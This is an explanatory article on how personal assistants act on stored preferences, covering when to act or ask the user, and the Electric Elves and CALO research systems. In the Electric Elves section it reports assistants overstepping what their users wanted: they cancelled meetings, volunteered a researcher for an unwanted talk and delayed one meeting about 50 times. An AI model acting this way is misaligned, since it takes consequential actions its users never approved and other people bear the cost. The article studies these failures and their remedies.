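# Personal assistants that act on stored preferences: what goes wrong, and how users can inspect and correct them

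## How an assistant turns stored preferences into actions

A software personal assistant is a program that acts for one person, for example by buying a ticket, moving a meeting, sending a reminder or negotiating a price. This distinguishes it from a program that only recommends which ticket to buy. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) define an advanced assistant as an agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. They also warn that more autonomy leaves more room for accidents, because users specify instructions badly and assistants misinterpret them.

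Since the late 1990s, researchers have built assistants that act on stored preferences. The first handled calendars and office chores, while newer ones use large language models and are built for almost anything a person can do through a browser. In all of them, the user's request leaves out most of what the user wants, so the assistant has to supply the rest from what it has stored.

### One booking, from request to payment

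Dana, a hypothetical user, flies to Chicago for work about once a month and has let an assistant book those trips for two years. In May she types, "Book us flights to Lisbon for the summer holiday, 11 to 25 July." "Us" means Dana, her husband and two small children.

The instruction gives a destination and dates, but doesn't mention price, departure times or layovers. The assistant finds two options. One costs $410 a seat, leaves at 5 a.m. and has a nine-hour layover. The other is nonstop and costs $520. The assistant then checks its preference memory, the stored record of Dana's presumed preferences, and finds the line "always the cheapest flight". So it picks the $410 fare, enters four passengers' names and charges her card $1,640.

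The whole sequence fits in one line:

a = π(i, o, m)

Here i is the instruction, o is the set of options the assistant has observed, m is the preference memory, and a is the action it takes, which can be a purchase, a question to Dana, or nothing at all. π is the policy, meaning whatever determines the action in a given situation. If Dana edits m, the same request and flights can lead to a different purchase, so for practical purposes her stored preferences are part of the policy.

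*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees the state of the world and everything the user does, but never the user's goal. Any earlier step may be evidence about that goal, so the assistant's policy assigns a probability to each action based on the whole history so far. The paper proves that finding the best such policy is computationally intractable in general, but that a simple short-sighted policy does nearly as well in a restricted version of the problem. The restricted version assumes that the assistant's actions never hurt the user, even when they are unhelpful. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant that suggests file folders, but not for one that can buy a non-refundable ticket.

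### Rules, trained models and notes

A hand-written policy is one that a person states in code, in a rule editor or in plain language, such as "On work trips, book the cheapest flight that lands before 8 p.m." Dana can read and change it, and she can predict what most changes will do. But she has to think of everything herself.

A learned policy is one that software infers from a person's past choices, answers or corrections. An early example is LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read incoming email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz describes training its text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. For each new message, the classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. LookOut kept learning by observing the user work. Users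 could change how high the probability had to be before LookOut offered help or acted, and how often it retrained. These controls are useful, but none of them is a statement of what the user wants, and most people could not proofread a set of numerical weights on bits of text.

Assistants today commonly combine the two types. A language model reads plain-language notes about the user, some in the user's own words and some inferred by the model, and decides what to do. Dana can read and delete a note as easily as a hand-written rule, but she can't see how the model will weigh that note against the others, because that part of the policy is still a trained model.

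The notes can also cover how the assistant should behave. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of personal agents, includes preferences about which actions an agent may take before getting approval. Another setting controls how far the agent expands a task. At the low end, the agent acts only on items the user named, and at the high end, it adds at least one more and labels it as an addition.

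How an assistant should use a note depends partly on who wrote it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent memory that keeps the user's replies word for word, in a store that the model can add to but not rewrite. A separate summary holds constraints and findings from tools, and links each entry to its provenance, the message or search result it came from. This design is meant to stop the agent from treating a fact it looked up as something the user asked for. For example, an agent that finds a larger size in stock should not assume that the customer wants to exchange for it. This memory lasts for a single session, whereas Dana's assistant has kept its memory for two years, which gives it more time to collect entries of doubtful origin.

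### When the user's wishes collide

So far Dana has made one request, and one note applied to it. Real users hand over several tasks at once, along with standing advice that may rule some of them out. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) proposed a model for this situation. Myers and Yorke-Smith worked on an office assistant called CALO at SRI International, a research institute.

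Myers and Yorke-Smith's model starts from a standard design for software agents, in which a program has beliefs (information about the world), desires (what it is meant to bring about) and intentions (tasks it has committed to, with plans). In practice, most such programs treated every desire as a goal to pursue. The model instead separates candidate goals from adopted goals. Whatever the user asks for becomes a candidate goal, and candidate goals may contradict each other. The assistant acts only on adopted goals, which must be consistent with one another, fit the assistant's beliefs, be achievable given existing commitments and resources, and be reasonable. The last test is a common-sense check. For example, a typical office worker who orders a laptop on Monday and asks for another on Tuesday has probably forgotten the first order.

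*A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, by Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, gives examples of the two kinds of standing advice a user can give an assistant. Goal advice limits what the assistant takes on ("Attend only one conference this summer"), while execution advice limits how it carries out a task ("Fly on a US carrier").

In a worked example from Myers and Yorke-Smith, an assistant is already buying a high-end laptop and arranging a trip to a conference and its workshops. The user then asks to attend a second conference, with high priority, but the funds won't cover all three. The assistant can refuse the new trip, drop the laptop or the first conference, cut the first trip down to the main conference and pay a penalty, or apply for a travel grant. The user has advised it not to drop anything. The assistant scores the remaining options and finds a tie between the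 shorter trip and the grant, so it asks the user, who tells it to do both.

The model does well when two wishes visibly conflict, but in Dana's case "Always the cheapest flight" and "book us flights to Lisbon" are consistent. There is enough money, and buying the cheapest ticket looks reasonable.

### Five ways the booking goes wrong

The simplest fault is a wrong record. For example, Dana once took an aisle seat because no window seats were left, and the assistant recorded this as "prefers aisle".

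Over-generalization means applying a preference to situations it was never meant to cover, as happened with Lisbon. "Always the cheapest flight" fairly summarizes two years of work trips, on which Dana travelled alone with one bag. None of those trips involved a small child and a nine-hour layover, so they provide little evidence of what Dana wants on a family holiday.

A missing exception resembles over-generalization, but the rule's scope is right. Dana does want the cheapest flight to Chicago, except when she has to give a presentation at nine the next morning. She never mentioned this because it never came up. The fix is one way to tell the two errors apart. An over-generalized rule needs a narrower scope ("on work trips"), while a rule with a missing exception needs only an "unless" clause.

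Another fault is preference drift, a change in what the user wants that the record does not yet reflect. Suppose Dana hurt her back in March and would now pay for legroom. Every entry was true when the assistant stored it, but her record still favors cheap seats. A long, consistent history makes this fault worse, because two years of earlier bookings outweigh any evidence from the two months since her injury.

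Finally, the assistant can misapply a correct record. Dana's record is "cheapest flight, counting bags", but the assistant sorts flights by the fare without bags. Editing the record won't help Dana, since it is already correct.

### Acting or asking

An assistant could avoid many of these faults by checking every detail with Dana, but then she might as well book the flights herself. The simplest rule for striking the balance needs three quantities. Let p be the chance that the assistant's choice is right, E the cost of an error, and I the cost of an interruption. Acting costs nothing extra if the choice is right and E if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − p) × E. Asking costs I every time, and the answer then prevents the error. The assistant should therefore act without asking if

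(1 − p) × E < I

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure which departure time Dana wants, she values the attention an interruption takes at $0.50, and changing the booking later costs $30. The expected cost of acting without asking is 0.05 × $30 = $1.50, which is more than $0.50, so the assistant should ask. For a $5 airline meal, the expected cost is $0.25, so it should order without asking. At 95% confidence, asking and acting break even when a mistake would cost $10. If the whole $1,640 for the Lisbon tickets is at stake, the assistant would have to be about 99.97% sure before buying them without asking.

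The reasoning goes back to Horvitz's work on LookOut in 1999. He gave a value to each of four outcomes (the system acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't) and calculated how probable it must be that the user wants the action before acting is better than doing nothing. If the system can also ask the user, there are two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds vary with circumstances. For example, an unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in other work, so the system should require a higher probability before acting. The short inequality leaves out the option of doing nothing because Dana has already asked for a flight.

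*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to many possible choices and questions. For each question, the method estimates how much asking it would improve the final decision, averaged over the likely answers, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It keeps asking the question with the highest result until no result is positive, then acts. If one question settles everything, this reduces to the inequality above. In one test, which is close to Dana's case, the model sees five of a user's past flight choices and must predict which of three new flights the user would pick. It can ask questions first. Across all tests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

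The most worrying assumption in the inequality is p, because it is the assistant's own estimate. If the assistant puts p at 0.95 for the $5 meal and the true figure is 0.80, the expected loss is $1.00, twice the cost of the question it didn't ask. Dong and colleagues checked the estimates of two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found them reasonably accurate for guessing animals and less so for diagnosing diseases. In a guessing game that mixed the two, with the highest penalty per question, the method scored −0.96 with Gemini, where never asking would have scored 0, because it still asked questions that weren't worth the penalty. Over-generalization causes the opposite error, too few questions. Two years of consistent choices give the assistant a very high p for Lisbon, so it doesn't ask Dana in the case where a question was needed.

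The rule also assumes that Dana answers promptly and correctly. Suppose she answers on her phone while standing in line and is right only 96% of the time. Asking then reduces the error rate by just one percentage point, which is worth $0.30 on the $30 mistake, so the assistant should act without asking. Slow answers also cost money, because fares rise while a question waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person supervising several agents, whose questions have to queue. An agent in this model can also keep searching for the missing detail, for example in old orders, and the number of failed searches determines whether it should search again or ask. Electric Elves, a set of office assistants from around 2000, had to deal with users who did not answer at all.

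The value of I isn't really constant either. Zhang and colleagues count a question as a greater demand on the user's attention if it is hard to read or if the agent could have looked up the answer. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions cut this demand by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task score, so many of the questions added little. Checking each question against the memory of earlier answers cut the demand by another 13%. Models also respond to a plain description of how busy the user is. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of tasks with missing details, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got more out of each question when its instructions made the user's time sound more valuable.

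Dana first has to decide whether to hand over the booking at all. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that whether she should depends on how far the system's values differ from the user's, how accurate its information is, and what actions it can take. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of Dana's tastes may still be worth using if it is much better than she is at finding fares.

### What the user can catch

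Inspection means finding out what the policy is, by reading it or by seeing what it does in sample situations. By reading the notes, Dana will catch a wrong record or a drifted preference. Reading is less likely to reveal over-generalization and missing exceptions, because "always the cheapest flight" looks fine to someone thinking about a trip to Chicago. Trying the policy on a made-up family holiday would expose the problem. Trial runs are also the only form of inspection that can reveal a correct note wrongly applied, but Dana has to think of the right situation to test.

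An explanation is an account of why the assistant took a particular action. "Chosen because you always take the cheapest flight" would immediately show Dana the over-generalization. Explanations also help reveal wrong records, drift and missing exceptions, because they show the record alongside the case it was applied to. They are less dependable when the assistant misapplies a record. An explanation that cites "cheapest flight, counting bags" would sound right even if the assistant had miscalculated the total, so Dana would need to see the sums.

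With confirmation, the assistant asks for approval before it acts. This can catch all five faults, because Dana judges the booking itself and doesn't need to know what is in the memory. But the request has to show the detail that is wrong. For example, "Buy four tickets to Lisbon for $1,640?" leaves out the layover. And an assistant that follows the act-or-ask rule won't ask at all when its confidence is mistakenly high.

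A user overrides a decision by stopping, reversing or replacing it. This works against any of the faults once Dana has noticed the result, but it gets more expensive with time. Stopping the purchase before the card payment is free, while the cost of cancelling afterwards depends on the fare. An override also corrects only one action. If Dana cancels the Lisbon tickets, "always the cheapest flight" will still apply to the next holiday unless she edits the note or the assistant learns from the correction.

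## Electric Elves: office and travel assistants that acted on learned rules

In June 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using software assistants in their own office. They called the project Electric Elves and each assistant Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. If its user was running late for a meeting, a Friday could postpone it and notify the other invitees' Fridays. It could also order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk at the group's research meeting.

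*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues) describes a system of about 15 agents. Nine were personal assistants, called Fridays, and the others did shared jobs such as tracking visitors' flights. Each Friday located its user by combining information from the user's calendar, a GPS receiver attached to a handheld computer, infrared signals inside the building and activity on the user's workstation. For lunch meetings, the agents picked dishes that other people had rated highly and faxed the order to a nearby restaurant.

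### Learning when to act alone

The researchers began with a method from the Calendar Apprentice (CAP), a 1994 program that learned how its user liked to schedule meetings. CAP only gave advice, so the user could ignore a badly chosen time without anyone else being affected. A Friday sent its decision straight to the other participants, often while its user was away.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains how a Friday learned. Whenever a decision came up, the Friday recorded a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user what to do. Each situation and its answer became a training example for C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees. C4.5 finds the attribute that best separates the examples by answer, for instance one that puts most "delay" cases in one group and most "cancel" cases in another. It splits the examples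 on that attribute, then repeats the search within each group until nearly all the answers in a group are the same or the group is too small to split. Then it prunes branches that seem to be due to chance. Each path through the finished tree is a rule, such as "if the meeting has two people and the user is outside the department at the start time, delay it by 15 minutes".

Each Friday also asked whether its user wanted it to make such decisions on its own in future. C4.5 used those answers to build a second tree, which determined whether to act or ask. If the result was "act", Friday did what the first tree recommended. This was an attempt at adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies how much it decides for itself and leaves the rest to a person.

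Early tests went well, but it soon turned out that a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer. The other participants sat in the meeting room, not knowing whether the user was coming. So the researchers had Friday make the decision itself if the user didn't reply within five minutes.

### Four failures

Performance improved, and the group began running the system around the clock. Scerri and colleagues then list four "dramatic failures".

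Friday, the assistant used by the researcher Milind Tambe, wrongly cancelled his meeting with the director of his division. It had over-generalized from its training examples, which happens easily when there are few examples and many attributes. Suppose a decision tree has seen four meetings, two of which the user cancelled, and can choose among 12 yes-or-no attributes that have nothing to do with cancelling. Each attribute has a 1 in 8 chance of separating the four meetings perfectly by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (7/8)¹², or about 80%. After ten meetings, that chance is about 2%.

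Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a talk he was unwilling to give. According to Chalupsky and colleagues, the agent tried to ask first, but when no answer came within the time limit, it followed an incorrect rule that C4.5 had learned from a few examples. The time limit also forced David Pynadath's Friday to make a choice, and it wrongly cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting.

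The time limit affected exactly the decisions that users had wanted to keep. It applied only when the second tree's result was "ask", so the agent would ask and then guess if no reply came within five minutes. That was far too short for some questions. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes for a dialog box on the user's workstation, an hour for a message to a handheld, and about two days for a question about whether to give a talk. If a reply is equally likely to arrive at any moment, as they model it, the chance of getting one within five minutes is 63% at the workstation and 8% on the handheld. For a talk it is about 0.2%, so the agent would almost always have decided alone.

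In the remaining case, a Friday agent correctly applied a learned rule and delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. A single five-minute delay helps a late user a little, but the rule didn't account for the inconvenience to everyone else, and the agent didn't plan far enough ahead to replace many small delays with one large one. The simple act-or-ask inequality would not have prevented this either if E and I covered only the harm to the user from errors and interruptions.

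### Putting a price on silence

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the choice between acting and asking was too narrow. An agent can ask, wait, postpone the meeting to allow more time for an answer, ask again and finally act. They call such a sequence a transfer-of-control strategy and write it as a string of letters. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide", and D stands for an action that allows more time, such as a delay.

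To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each, meaning its average value once every possible reply time has been weighted by its probability. For asking, waiting until time T and then acting, it is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t. Q_user and Q_agent are the expected values of a decision by the user and by the agent, with the loss from possible mistakes already subtracted. W(t) is the value lost by keeping everyone waiting until t. The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where no reply does.

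Suppose Dana, the traveller from the earlier example, has not turned up for a meeting with her director. Her own decision about what to do would be worth 20 points. Her assistant's would be worth only 2, because it might cancel the meeting by mistake. Scerri and colleagues assume this tenfold gap for important meetings. Each minute the others wait subtracts 1 point.

If the assistant acts at once, the expected utility is 2. If Dana is at her desk, where she takes five minutes on average to reply, the assistant does better to ask her and wait up to five minutes. She has a 63% chance of replying in time, and the average wait is 3.2 minutes, so the expected utility is 0.63 × 20 + 0.37 × 2 − 3.2, or about 10.2. If she has only her handheld, the chance of a reply in time falls to 8% and the average wait rises to 4.8 minutes, so asking gives 0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 2 − 4.8, or about −1.4. This is worse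 than acting at once because the others usually wait the full five minutes and still get the assistant's guess.

Postponing helps in the second case. If the assistant moves the meeting back an hour, it loses 4 points for the disruption, but Dana has that hour to answer and nobody is left waiting in the room. The result is 0.63 × 20 + 0.37 × 2 − 4, or about 9.4, almost as good as finding her at her desk.

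For a routine meeting, the assistant's deciding at once might be worth 18 points, while asking Dana at her desk would be worth only about 16.1, because her slightly better judgment doesn't make up for the wait.

How long an assistant should wait for a reply depends on how the cost of waiting grows. At a steady 1 point a minute, the assistant at Dana's desk would do even better with no time limit, averaging 15 points (20 minus 5 for the average five-minute wait). Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude that an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting if the cost doesn't accelerate and a reply stays equally likely from minute to minute. For meetings, however, they assume that the cost grows exponentially, which makes waiting indefinitely the worst choice. Its expected utility was −277 even in the most favorable case they calculated, a small meeting with the user in the office.

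The researchers calculated the values below for a user who stays in one place. They class a meeting as small if the user participates actively and large if the user participates passively.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, at meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
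| Large, in office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
| Large, at meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking first and acting later usually does much better than the alternatives. But when the meeting is large and the user is away from the department, asking first is no better than acting at once, and an extra delay halves the value. These figures depend on the researchers' estimates of reply times and costs, and don't measure what users gained.

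Horvitz's calculation for LookOut did not account for the possibility that the user wouldn't answer, which made sense for one person at a workstation. Scerri and colleagues show that when waiting for an answer can cause harm, the best action can change even if the system's estimate of the user's goal stays the same.

The researchers also found a need for longer strategies beyond their own office. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70% of cases the best strategy contained more than one transfer of control. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, it was usually best to give that person a brief chance to decide and then act.

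### A policy that plans ahead

The researchers replaced the decision trees with Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The value of a state s is

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here R is the immediate reward for action a, and the sum is the average value of the states that might follow. A standard algorithm, value iteration, starts with rough values and updates them repeatedly until they barely change. The policy is then to take the action with the highest total in each state.

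Each state in a Friday agent's model recorded details such as the time relative to the meeting, the user's location, earlier delays and whether the user had replied. Each meeting had about 2,800 states. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that its user would or wouldn't attend. The reward rose if the user replied and if the meeting took place, particularly with the user present. It fell when people had to wait, when Friday moved the meeting, and when Friday sent the user a message, and it fell more for a phone message than for a dialog box. The penalty for repeated delays effectively prevented Friday from delaying a meeting a fourth time.

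In a sample policy from Chalupsky and colleagues, if the user hasn't arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks what to do. It keeps waiting for an answer at the scheduled start, and five minutes later it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. At each point it can change course if the user replies or moves, whereas the earlier version had only one fallback.

After the change, the Fridays never repeated any of the four failures. A single long delay scored better than a string of short ones. Because wrongful cancellations carried a heavy penalty, the agents asked before cancelling, and when an agent's judgment was poor, it could give the user more time to answer. According to Scerri and colleagues, the remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

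Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The Fridays usually made at least half of those delays on their own. Users also stopped sending most of their emails about late starts. This is good evidence that the redesigned assistants were useful to this group. But the group included the people who built the assistants, who understood them far better than an ordinary office worker would, and there was no comparison group.

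The redesign also addressed over-generalization partly by relying less on learning. Under C4.5, a Friday inferred what its user wanted from a few answers. In the new version, the researchers set most of the costs and values themselves, though the agents could still learn some probabilities, such as how likely a user was to arrive on time. Scerri and colleagues thought C4.5 might eventually have learned to balance the costs and handle the special cases, but only with a very large amount of training data.

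Some of the agents' work did not require an MDP. To choose speakers for research meetings, the agents held auctions in which each user's Friday agent reported whether the user was able and willing to give the talk. The system chose the speaker automatically in five of seven auctions, and a person stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor. Conditions varied so little between auctions that the researchers could replace the MDP with three lines of code for "wait for the human, then act", a policy that a user could actually read. Tested on logs of three earlier auctions, this code closed them within hours of when the MDP had.

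### Lateness, thresholds and lunch

A Friday could not detect whether its user intended to come to a meeting, so it relied on location and assumed that someone away from the department shortly before the start would probably be late. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent classed them as late and delayed the meeting. They were working around the assistant's limited information, and this kind of inconvenience is easy to miss because a log would record only a meeting that started on time.

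The model also assumed any reply was correct. If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, Friday planned as if the user would arrive at exactly the new time. The model treated each decision separately, although a user who gets five questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly.

The policy could also change in ways a user wouldn't expect. As Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for moving a meeting, the number of states in which Friday would ask the user rose, then fell. When the penalty was low, mistakes did little harm, so the agent acted without asking. When it was very high, moving the meeting was clearly the wrong choice, so the agent again had little reason to ask. A user who told such an assistant to take delays more seriously might therefore get fewer questions.

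Expected reply times had a similar effect. As they grew, the number of questions the assistant asked stayed fairly steady, then dropped quickly around a certain point. An assistant that had always asked the user could therefore suddenly stop asking. The settings in daily use were in ranges where small changes made little difference, but the researchers warn that other applications might be more sensitive.

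Users could at least set limits by writing constraints, using a tool the researchers provided because they found in practice that people wanted a say in when their Friday acted alone. Some users forbade their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required the agent to ask them in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would answer. A constraint could also require an action or an outcome.

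These constraints were hand-written rules added to a computed policy, and they overrode expected utility. The algorithm worked backward from each forbidden state, also forbidding any earlier state in which every action could lead to a violation. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the resulting policy never breaks a prohibition, provided that a policy satisfying it exists. If a prohibition conflicted with a requirement, the prohibition took precedence, and the agent could detect the conflict and notify the user.

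The guarantee covers only the constraints a user thought to write down. The researchers pooled all their users' constraints and got just ten distinct ones, more than any single user was able or willing to supply. Together, the ten removed 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration and cut the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5, but the MDP still determined most of the choices. A constraint that always requires the agent to ask can also bring back the original problem, because the meeting room may fill up while the user is on the phone.

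Scerri and colleagues left for future work a simple remedy in which the agent takes reversible actions and lets the user undo them. This would work better for a 15-minute delay than for a cancellation, because the other participants may have filled the cancelled meeting's slot by the time the user objects.

### What colleagues could see

The group had designed Electric Elves to study how software agents coordinate. A later retrospective lists privacy and office social norms among the research issues nobody had anticipated. It is included in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

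The most obvious privacy leak was the user's location, which each Friday agent posted on a web page. This saved colleagues from having to look for people, but users felt they had less privacy when an agent tracked them and continually published where they were. They also worried about the credit card numbers the agents held for ordering lunch.

The assistants also revealed users' preferences to other users. Users could watch the speaker auctions, and a screenshot in the article by Scerri and colleagues shows that Jay Modi's Friday had bid that he was capable of giving the presentation but unwilling. A person might give a colleague a polite excuse such as "I'm busy that week", but the assistant reported the stored preference directly because the auction required it.

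Ratings of importance can leak less directly, through the assistant's actions. A Friday compared a meeting's value with and without its user, which influenced whether it delayed the meeting or let the others start. Colleagues who saw one person's agent repeatedly postpone their meetings, but never the director's, could guess the ranking. Hiding the numbers would not entirely prevent this, since the assistant has to act on them in front of other people. Users wouldn't spot this risk by reading the memory either, because an accurate entry can still be embarrassing.

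### The Travel Elves

The same project produced assistants for business travel. The office agents already checked visitors' flights and postponed meetings if a visitor was late. This work depends less on the user's tastes than on outside information, such as arrival times and restaurant addresses, which the agents extracted from websites.

Those facts could be wrong even if the stored preferences were perfect. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that a small change in a site's layout could break the rules for extracting data from it. An agent might then read the wrong part of the page. The error is in what the assistant observes, so correcting its stored preferences would not fix it.

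Their remedy was a system that learned what correct data looks like. A street address, for example, often starts with a number followed by a capitalized word. If newly extracted data no longer fitted the usual patterns, the system could detect the failure, search the changed page for text that did fit, and learn new extraction rules from it. This works well for a restaurant's address, which rarely changes, but less well for flight arrivals, where a wrong time can have the same form as the right one.

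The Travel Elves, which monitored trips, eventually went into use at DARPA, the US defense research agency. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) write in *Beyond the elves: Making intelligent agents intelligent* that "things did not go exactly as planned" there. They drew lessons and new research problems from the trouble, and their subtitle suggests that they thought much of the work remained.

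## CALO: an assistant that could be asked why

Like the Electric Elves, the office assistant CALO acted on rules its user had often never seen. Programmers wrote some of its procedures, and CALO learned others wholly or partly on its own. An employee who found it waiting for a second signature might wonder who had decided on that step. CALO's developers therefore gave it a way to answer questions about what it was doing and why.

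CALO, short for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, was SRI's part of a DARPA program called Personalized Assistant that Learns. SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, a short history of the work, describes a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, while MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) counts 25 universities and corporations. SRI used the research to create Siri, which became a separate company in 2007. Apple bought it in 2010.

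CALO had so many contributors that one action could depend on a hand-written procedure, a learned preference and a fact from a website, each handled by a different group's software. To explain that action, CALO had to draw on all three.

### Buying a laptop

The explanation system is called ICEE (Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment). McGuinness, Glass and colleagues illustrate it in *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* with the example of an employee who has told CALO to buy a laptop. CALO gets quotes from three sources, gets a signature on an approval form, and sends the order to the purchasing department. Generally, each step can start only after the previous one ends.

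If the employee asks "Why are you doing this?" while CALO is waiting for the signature, ICEE can answer in several ways and picks one based on the situation, earlier exchanges and the user's preferences. The simplest is to name the larger task, by saying that CALO is trying to buy a laptop and needs approval to do so. ICEE then suggests follow-up questions, such as why the step isn't finished, when it will be, and what sources CALO used.

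Even this short answer rests on a fuller justification, which has the form of a logical proof. The conclusion is that CALO is currently carrying out some task T, and three claims support it:

- **Relevance:** T serves a goal that the user already knows about and accepts. The employee asked for a laptop, and the purchase needs approval.
- **Applicability:** the conditions for starting T held when it started. CALO had its three quotes.
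- **Termination:** at least one condition for ending T is still unmet. Nobody has signed the form.

Each claim deals with a different complaint. If the employee cancelled the laptop last week, the relevance claim shows that CALO missed the cancellation. If only two suppliers replied, the mistake is in the applicability claim. If the employee wants to know what is taking so long, the termination claim contains the answer. McGuinness and colleagues point out that earlier explanation systems mostly covered how a program reached a conclusion and generally ignored termination. Unlike a conclusion, which is finished as soon as the program reaches it, an office task can be stuck for days.

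The applicability claim can also include the reasons CALO preferred T to the alternatives. The laptop example omits these reasons, but they matter most for an assistant that acts on someone's tastes. Dana, the traveller with the Lisbon tickets, needs to know why the assistant chose the 5 a.m. flight over the nonstop one, not that buying a ticket is a step in booking a holiday.

### The record behind the answer

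ICEE can answer these questions because SPARK, the program that runs CALO's tasks, keeps track of its own work. A separate program queries SPARK about its current intentions, the procedure that led to each one, and the conditions that held before that procedure ran. It then repeats these queries for whatever supports those intentions and procedures. The result is an execution trace, a record of the current state and the decisions that led to it.

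According to an earlier version of the paper by McGuinness and colleagues, the database links each intention to the procedure that created it. It also lists the values CALO filled in, such as a price, and the ending conditions that were and weren't satisfied. SPARK can also supply information about future steps and the alternatives it had at past decisions. ICEE selects the entries relevant to the question and puts them into words.

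The trace includes the sources of CALO's procedures and facts. Suppose a user once told CALO to get two approvals for any purchase over $2,500. When the user later asks why CALO is still waiting, ICEE can cite that instruction and say when CALO learned it. A user who had meant the rule only for furniture would then see that CALO had over-generalized. If CALO has misread a supplier's website, the trace will contain the wrong price, but it will also name the website, so the user can check the price there.

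A trace can show that CALO followed its procedure, but not that the procedure was a good one. The relevance claim goes only as far as a goal the user accepts and doesn't establish whether three quotes are worth the delay. McGuinness and colleagues were also still extending ICEE to handle learned procedures, conflicts and failures, which are the cases in which a user is most likely to ask why.

### What users said they wanted

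The developers needed to know what people would ask before deciding which questions ICEE should answer. *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) sorted possible questions into types and proposed several ways of answering each. The team also interviewed people who had used CALO.

A preliminary report by McGuinness and colleagues describes interviews with ten users at SRI who worked with CALO for about two weeks. The interviewers wanted to know what affected users' trust in CALO and what users would like to ask it. They followed a script of open-ended and ranking questions.

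Many users said that transparency would help them trust CALO. Most were wary of how opaque it was, whatever their technical background. The users included an active CALO developer and someone who had known nothing about the project. When users couldn't see the reasoning behind an action, they distrusted the result and tended to check it even if it looked reasonable.

Many users also said they couldn't tell whether to trust a result because they didn't know what information CALO had used. They expected that seeing the sources would let them trust results with little or no further checking. This is slightly worrying, because knowing the source can replace checking only if the source is right and CALO has read it correctly.

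The developers used this feedback to choose which questions ICEE would answer first. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) reports the full study. It identifies eight themes that significantly affected users' trust and concludes that explanations could address most of the concerns users raised.

The preliminary report is thin evidence for that conclusion. All ten users worked at the institute that led the project and knew in advance that the interview would be about trust and understanding. CALO only simulated purchases at that stage, so nobody had to decide whether to let it spend real money. Most importantly, the interviews recorded what users said they wanted but didn't test whether explanations helped them catch CALO's mistakes.

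Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, compared users who received explanations with users who did not. They gave 15 people a program that labels passages of an interview transcript, and asked them several times during the task how much they trusted it. The paper describes two users with explanations in detail, and their trust rose and then fell back to where it began. Trust only declined in two users without explanations. Overall trust did not differ statistically significantly between the groups.

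The users' comments are more informative than the ratings. Users who saw explanations talked mainly about how well the program performed, and lost trust when they thought it was getting worse. Users without explanations complained that they couldn't see how it worked, much as CALO's users had. So explanations may help people base their trust on performance, but the paper doesn't report how often users corrected wrong labels or left correct ones unchanged.

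### Does an explanation improve judgment?

A user who approves everything an assistant proposes trusts it a great deal and catches none of its errors. Researchers call this overreliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect output from an AI system or delegating a decision to it when that is inappropriate. To detect overreliance, a study has to measure how people respond to right and wrong proposals separately. If q is the share of proposals that are right, then

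accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × C

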